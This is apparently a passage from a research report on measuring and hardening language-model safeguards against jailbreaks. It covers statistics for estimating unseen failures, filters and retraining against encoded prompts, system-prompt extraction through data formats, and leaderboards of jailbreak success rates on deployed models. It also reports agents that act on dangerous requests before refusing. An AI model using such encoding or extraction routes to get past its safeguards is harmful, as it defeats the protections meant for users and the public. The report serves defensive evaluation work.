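If five behaviours have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new behaviour is about one in 2,000.

Behaviours seen once are informative because they only just made it into the sample. If behaviour *i* has probability pᵢ on each test, the expected chance that the next test shows something missed in the first *n* is

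Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^n

while the expected value of f₁ / n is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is almost 1 for rare behaviours.

A new behaviour isn't necessarily a failure, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about campaigns that have found no errors. For such campaigns, counting only failures would give an estimate of zero, however few tests the fuzzer had run.

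Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images, and counted each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was seven in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide because it fell from about 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, which wrongly suggested that discoveries were speeding up.

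A related formula estimates how many species remain unseen, using the number seen exactly twice, f₂:

unseen species ≈ f₁² / (2 f₂)

At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen twice, and the estimate was that about 1,430 more remained unseen. By the end of the week it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably about 1,000 paths too high, although it correctly showed that there were more to find.

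A widely used service can still have many failures even when the estimate is low. If a million user requests resembled the 10,000 tests in the example above, about 500 requests would show behaviour that the tests had missed.

### When the estimate breaks down

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which isn't true of fuzzers that learn from their results. Böhme tried the methods on one such fuzzer, AFL, with six programs, and found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But the search could make sudden progress that nobody could have predicted from earlier tests. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, Böhme's formula predicted that AFL would cover 71.7 per cent of the code's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3 per cent.

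AFL at least looks for new behaviour, whereas most language-model fuzzers reward repeated success. If such a fuzzer spends 9,000 of its 10,000 tests on variants of one template, few behaviours will appear exactly once. The estimate will then be low because the search has narrowed, even if the model has many untested weaknesses.

Counts from an old version of a model may not apply to its replacement, and developers can change a commercial service without telling outside testers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian rule for ending language-model evaluations early, warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if test items are chosen adaptively or the model changes during testing.

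The estimate also depends on how replies are grouped. If every differently worded reply counted as a new behaviour, nearly all 10,000 replies would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. If replies were grouped only by Maddula's four labels, the estimate would soon fall to zero.

### Use on language models

Researchers have applied Good–Turing methods to language models, though apparently not to jailbreak fuzzing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses them to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs.

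Li and colleagues' work on coding agents is the closest to safety testing. They wanted a rule that lets developers check the results after every test and stop when the risk looks low enough. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't allow this, because a tester who keeps checking is likely to stop during a lucky streak.

Their solution uses an imaginary gambler. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 per cent. Each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance were exactly 10 per cent, the average multiplier would be

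0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

so the game would be fair, and the gambler would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10 per cent. It would take 32 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, because early in testing most failures are new and would ruin a gambler who started at once.

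Li and colleagues tested the method by drawing sessions at random from a set of 4,961 and treating a judge model's labels as correct. The bound was tighter than those based on the Good–Turing estimate and held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97 per cent of trials. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. A version that used a cheaper, less accurate judge for most labels needed only 896 accurate labels, but 8,943 sessions.

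The method can correct for adaptive testing if testers know how much more often they chose each task than users would. They may be able to estimate this for ordinary use of a coding agent. For jailbreaks, nobody knows how often attackers will try each kind of prompt, and attackers can look for kinds that the developers have not tested.

A 10 per cent threshold would also be far too high for most safeguards. In the simplified game, showing that the chance of a new kind of failure was below one in a million would take about three million tests without finding one, or 35 days at one second per test. Even then, the bound would give all failures equal weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't rule out a failure that is extremely rare but very harmful.

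## How are the results used to strengthen safeguards, and how do deployed systems fare?

A developer who learns that an encoding gets past a safeguard can decode the input, flag unusual text, retrain the model or its filters, or reword the model's instructions. Most of these fixes also affect people who use unusual text for ordinary reasons.

### Restoring ordinary text

Compatibility normalisation, a standard Unicode procedure, replaces decorative and full-width letters with ordinary ones. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because the two are different letters, so look-alikes need a separate substitution table. Software can also delete invisible characters.

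These steps can all damage legitimate text. Normalisation turns x² into x2, which changes a maths question. Replacing look-alike letters would garble Russian unless the software did so only in words that mix alphabets. Some invisible characters are also needed to join the parts of a family emoji or to spell Persian words correctly. A developer can limit the damage by sending the normalised copy only to the filter and the original to the model.

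Zhang, Xu and colleagues' wrapper test suggests that the benefit of restoring the characters depends on the model. Doing so should remove most of Qwen 2.5 7B's extra refusals of harmless requests but few of Llama 3.1 8B's, because the wrapper caused most of those.

Noncanonical tokenization is easier to undo. A service can turn the tokens back into text and run its own tokenizer again, which restores the canonical split without changing any characters. Ordinary chat interfaces already do this in effect, but the method can't help with encodings that change the characters.

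A different kind of retokenizing splits the text at random to disrupt attacks that depend on exact tokens. This would lower performance somewhat, as Zheng and colleagues found on benchmarks, and might weaken refusals, as Geh and colleagues found on small models.

### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for signs of encoding without decoding anything. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token, which is lower for encoded text than for ordinary English because tokenizers cut encoded text into shorter pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter cipher, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text whose average is below a threshold, 2.92 for this tokenizer. It adds almost no computation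 because the service tokenizes the text anyway.

To test a filter that detects encoded prompts, Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog collected about 20,000 English prompts and put each into five encodings. Across four tokenizers, the filter distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.1 to 99.9 per cent accuracy. They seem to have chosen each threshold using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, so these figures may be slightly too high.

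They don't report false alarms separately, but their figures allow an estimate. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which would make sense if nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. In that case, the filter flagged between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of ordinary prompts, depending on the tokenizer. If one prompt in a thousand on a real service were encoded, about four in five alarms would be false even at the lower rate. Many of the encoded prompts it caught would also be harmless, since programmers paste Base64 into chats for good reasons. The filter is therefore better suited to picking out prompts for closer inspection than to blocking them.

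The filter did much worse at separating encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic, which these tokenizers also cut into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest also running GPT-2's tokenizer, which often needs several tokens for a single Chinese character. Decoding those tokens one by one gives text longer than the original, whereas for English the lengths are equal. The service can use the ratio of the two lengths to recognise text in such scripts and judge it separately. The study didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic, and it reports no separate results for program code or emoji.

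The researchers suggest detecting encoded passages inside ordinary prose by applying the filter to a short window that slides along the prompt. They illustrate this with an example but give no error rates. A long prompt contains many windows, and an unusual name or file identifier in any of them could trigger a false alarm. The method is also unlikely to catch rewritings that use ordinary words, such as translations into a language the tokenizer handles well.

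### Decoding before classification

A filter that decodes a request first can judge its content instead of its appearance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, recommends filters that can read common encodings, structured data and text inside images. The report doesn't measure the benefit, but it could be large, since the two filters that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested blocked almost no requests in genuine ciphers. If those requests were correctly decoded first, each filter should do about as well as it does on plain text.

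False alarms should then also be similar to those on plain text, provided the decoder checks that its output reads like language. The main difficulty is choosing which encodings to try, because a decoder can't test thousands of possible chains on every message. FAR.AI's tests used only one transformation at a time because chains tended to produce prompts that models couldn't parse. That suggests a shorter list might cover most of the risk, although some of Huang's compositions worked on models from 2024.

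A developer can avoid the list by monitoring the model after it has decoded the request. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which may reveal harmful help even when the visible answer is encoded. They also recommend monitoring its internal activations, though this can detect encoded content only if the model understands it.

### Training on failures and testing for their return

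Developers can add successful attacks to the training data of a model or a filter. The security company F5 reports a case involving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had described a technique that got the model to write code for exploiting software flaws. After a US government directive restricted access by foreign nationals, Anthropic suspended the model worldwide for 18 days. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a retrained safety classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. F5 doesn't describe the technique as an encoding, and the figure doesn't cover other techniques or measure how many legitimate requests the new classifier blocks.

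The same repair could easily go wrong with encodings. If every encoded example in the training data is harmful, a model can learn to refuse anything in that encoding, much as Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly everything in look-alike characters. The training data would also need harmless requests in the same encodings.

Software developers keep each input that once crashed a program and rerun it after every change, a practice called regression testing. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Regression testing would have caught this failure. In the report's tests, low-skill attackers succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every area of harm.

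Regression tests on a language model need many repeats. If a jailbreak still succeeds one time in 20 after a repair, a single rerun will miss it 95 per cent of the time. Testers need to see the jailbreak fail in 59 out of 59 runs to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its success rate is below 5 per cent.

Exact copies of old attacks also make a weak test. Timm and colleagues expected widely circulated prompts to fail because providers patch them, so they kept the mechanism of each attack and wrote new text around it. They advise developers to turn each jailbreak they find into a reusable template. For an encoding-based jailbreak, such a test would include the original input, new requests and related encodings.

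Retesting every area of harm also matters, because a new version can improve in one area and get worse in others. With expert-guided attacks, FAR.AI found ten broadly effective jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, it found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

### Rewording system instructions

Developers who build products on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its system instructions, the hidden text that guides its behavior. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether better wording stops models from revealing these instructions. These attacks extract confidential text rather than harmful help, and the answer is encoded instead of the request.

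Researchers wrote 80 sets of instructions containing secrets such as access keys, and kept the 46 that every model protected when asked directly. They then asked seven models to output the instructions in various encodings and data formats. A judge model counted any full, partial or paraphrased disclosure as a leak. Next, a reasoning model rewrote each set of instructions. The new versions banned partial disclosure, told the model when to refuse, and gave confidentiality priority over any user request, but didn't mention particular encodings.

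The table gives the share of attempts that caused a leak, averaged over the 13 formats for which the study reports results.

| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral Small | 48% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 53% | 14% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 29% | 5% |

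The average over the seven models fell from 41 to 14 per cent, a large improvement for a change that needs no retraining. However, Llama 3 8B hardly improved, and it leaked slightly more often in three of the formats. GPT-4.1 mini still leaked 63 per cent of the rewritten instructions in its worst format.

Most leaks came through everyday data formats rather than ciphers. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to models processing such requests as formatting tasks rather than as requests for disclosure. If so, the weakness has little to do with reading unusual text, and the result may not carry over to encoded harmful requests.

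The study didn't test whether the rewritten instructions made models refuse legitimate formatting requests. The same model rewrote the instructions and judged the leaks, and the paper gives no figure for how often it agreed with human reviewers. The published rates for three of the models fit samples of about 30 instructions, not 46. All seven models are now old. Access keys are safer kept out of the instructions, because even a 3 per cent leak rate is too high for them.

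### How current systems fare

Several organisations publish regular tests of deployed models, but their headline figures don't separate encodings from other attacks, so readers can't use them to judge how well a model resists encoded prompts.

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues built attacks from 67 techniques, taken largely from public sources. Seventeen of the techniques transform the text or convert it to another medium. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then tested only the promising ones on 24 and then 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

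| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's combinations were far more likely to work than those from random search (77 per cent against 6 per cent on Grok 4.5). But both searches did best in the same areas of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so expertise seems mainly to have made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already found.

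The two zeros are good results, but they don't rule out working jailbreaks. Finding no successes among 1,000 random combinations implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent would work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, some 300,000 could still succeed. FAR.AI's judge also missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, and wrongly counted 2 per cent of the failed attempts as successes. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the test a floor and warns that a model with no universal jailbreak is not certified secure.

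FAR.AI also left out every method that adapts to a model's replies, including the fuzzers covered earlier. Its charts of individual techniques leave most of them unnamed, so readers can't tell how much the encodings contributed. The judge scores whether a reply is relevant to the original request, which should prevent most misunderstandings from counting as successes. But it doesn't record misunderstandings separately, so when an encoding fails, the model could have either refused the request or misread it.

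Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. In November 2026, this was 1.4 per cent for chemical and 2.9 per cent for biological misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent respectively on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, which count only attacks that work on most requests. In a public competition that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Of these attempts, 2.8 per cent succeeded, and only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

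A December 2026 test by the evaluation company Arena shows how much such rates can rise with repeated attempts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that Arena gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations, five times each. The models ran as agents, with access to software tools but not the internet. They complied in about 15 per cent of runs, and with 28.8 per cent of requests at least once. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2 per cent of runs. If its five attempts at each request had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95 per cent of requests, but the measured figure was 68.3 per cent.

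Arena's test also shows a new way for the oracle to misclassify a result. In 29.5 per cent of cases, according to 凤凰网, a model took an action before eventually refusing. An oracle that read only the final reply would have recorded these cases as refusals.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public tests with a new one using common adversarial techniques. It rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. If the harmless requests included text with look-alike characters, the index would penalise the blanket refusals seen with such text. The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without external filters. A difference in scores between the two groups may therefore reflect the filters as much as the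 models.

The evidence suggests that better safeguards make jailbreaks harder to find but do not eliminate them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that jailbreaks succeeded on every system tested, although the time needed to find them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Davies found only a weak relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards.

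### What researchers publish and withhold

Developers can use a collection of successful jailbreaks to find the exact inputs their safeguards need to block, but attackers can use the same inputs. Someone refused by one model can try them on others, and a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Publishing only the general mechanism reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since FAR.AI built many of its own attacks from publicly described mechanisms.

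FAR.AI published its overall results, its judging method and its error rates, but removed details of the successful jailbreaks. It sent the full report to the developers before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of the training data of future models, because a model trained on them could pass the test without being any safer against new attacks.

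Some material is safer to share. Zychlinski and Kainan released all their encoded prompts, which come mostly from collections of ordinary questions and instructions, so other researchers can check the filter's false alarms without receiving a set of working jailbreaks. Researchers can also withhold too much. Maddula did not release the raw replies, which would help to explain why two studies of the same model reached opposite results.

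Severity could guide how quickly developers repair a failure and how much researchers publish about it. FAR.AI's cost estimate is one way to grade severity. FAR.AI multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of candidate attacks an attacker would have to try and the number of attempts needed to test each one, and adjusts for near-duplicates. It calls safeguards weak if the estimate is below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that.

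The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they don't measure how much damage a successful answer could do. A rating for an encoding failure would need to include that damage, how many requests the encoding works on, and whether the answers remain accurate. Otherwise, an encoding that produces fluent but wrong instructions could get the same rating as one that produces usable instructions.
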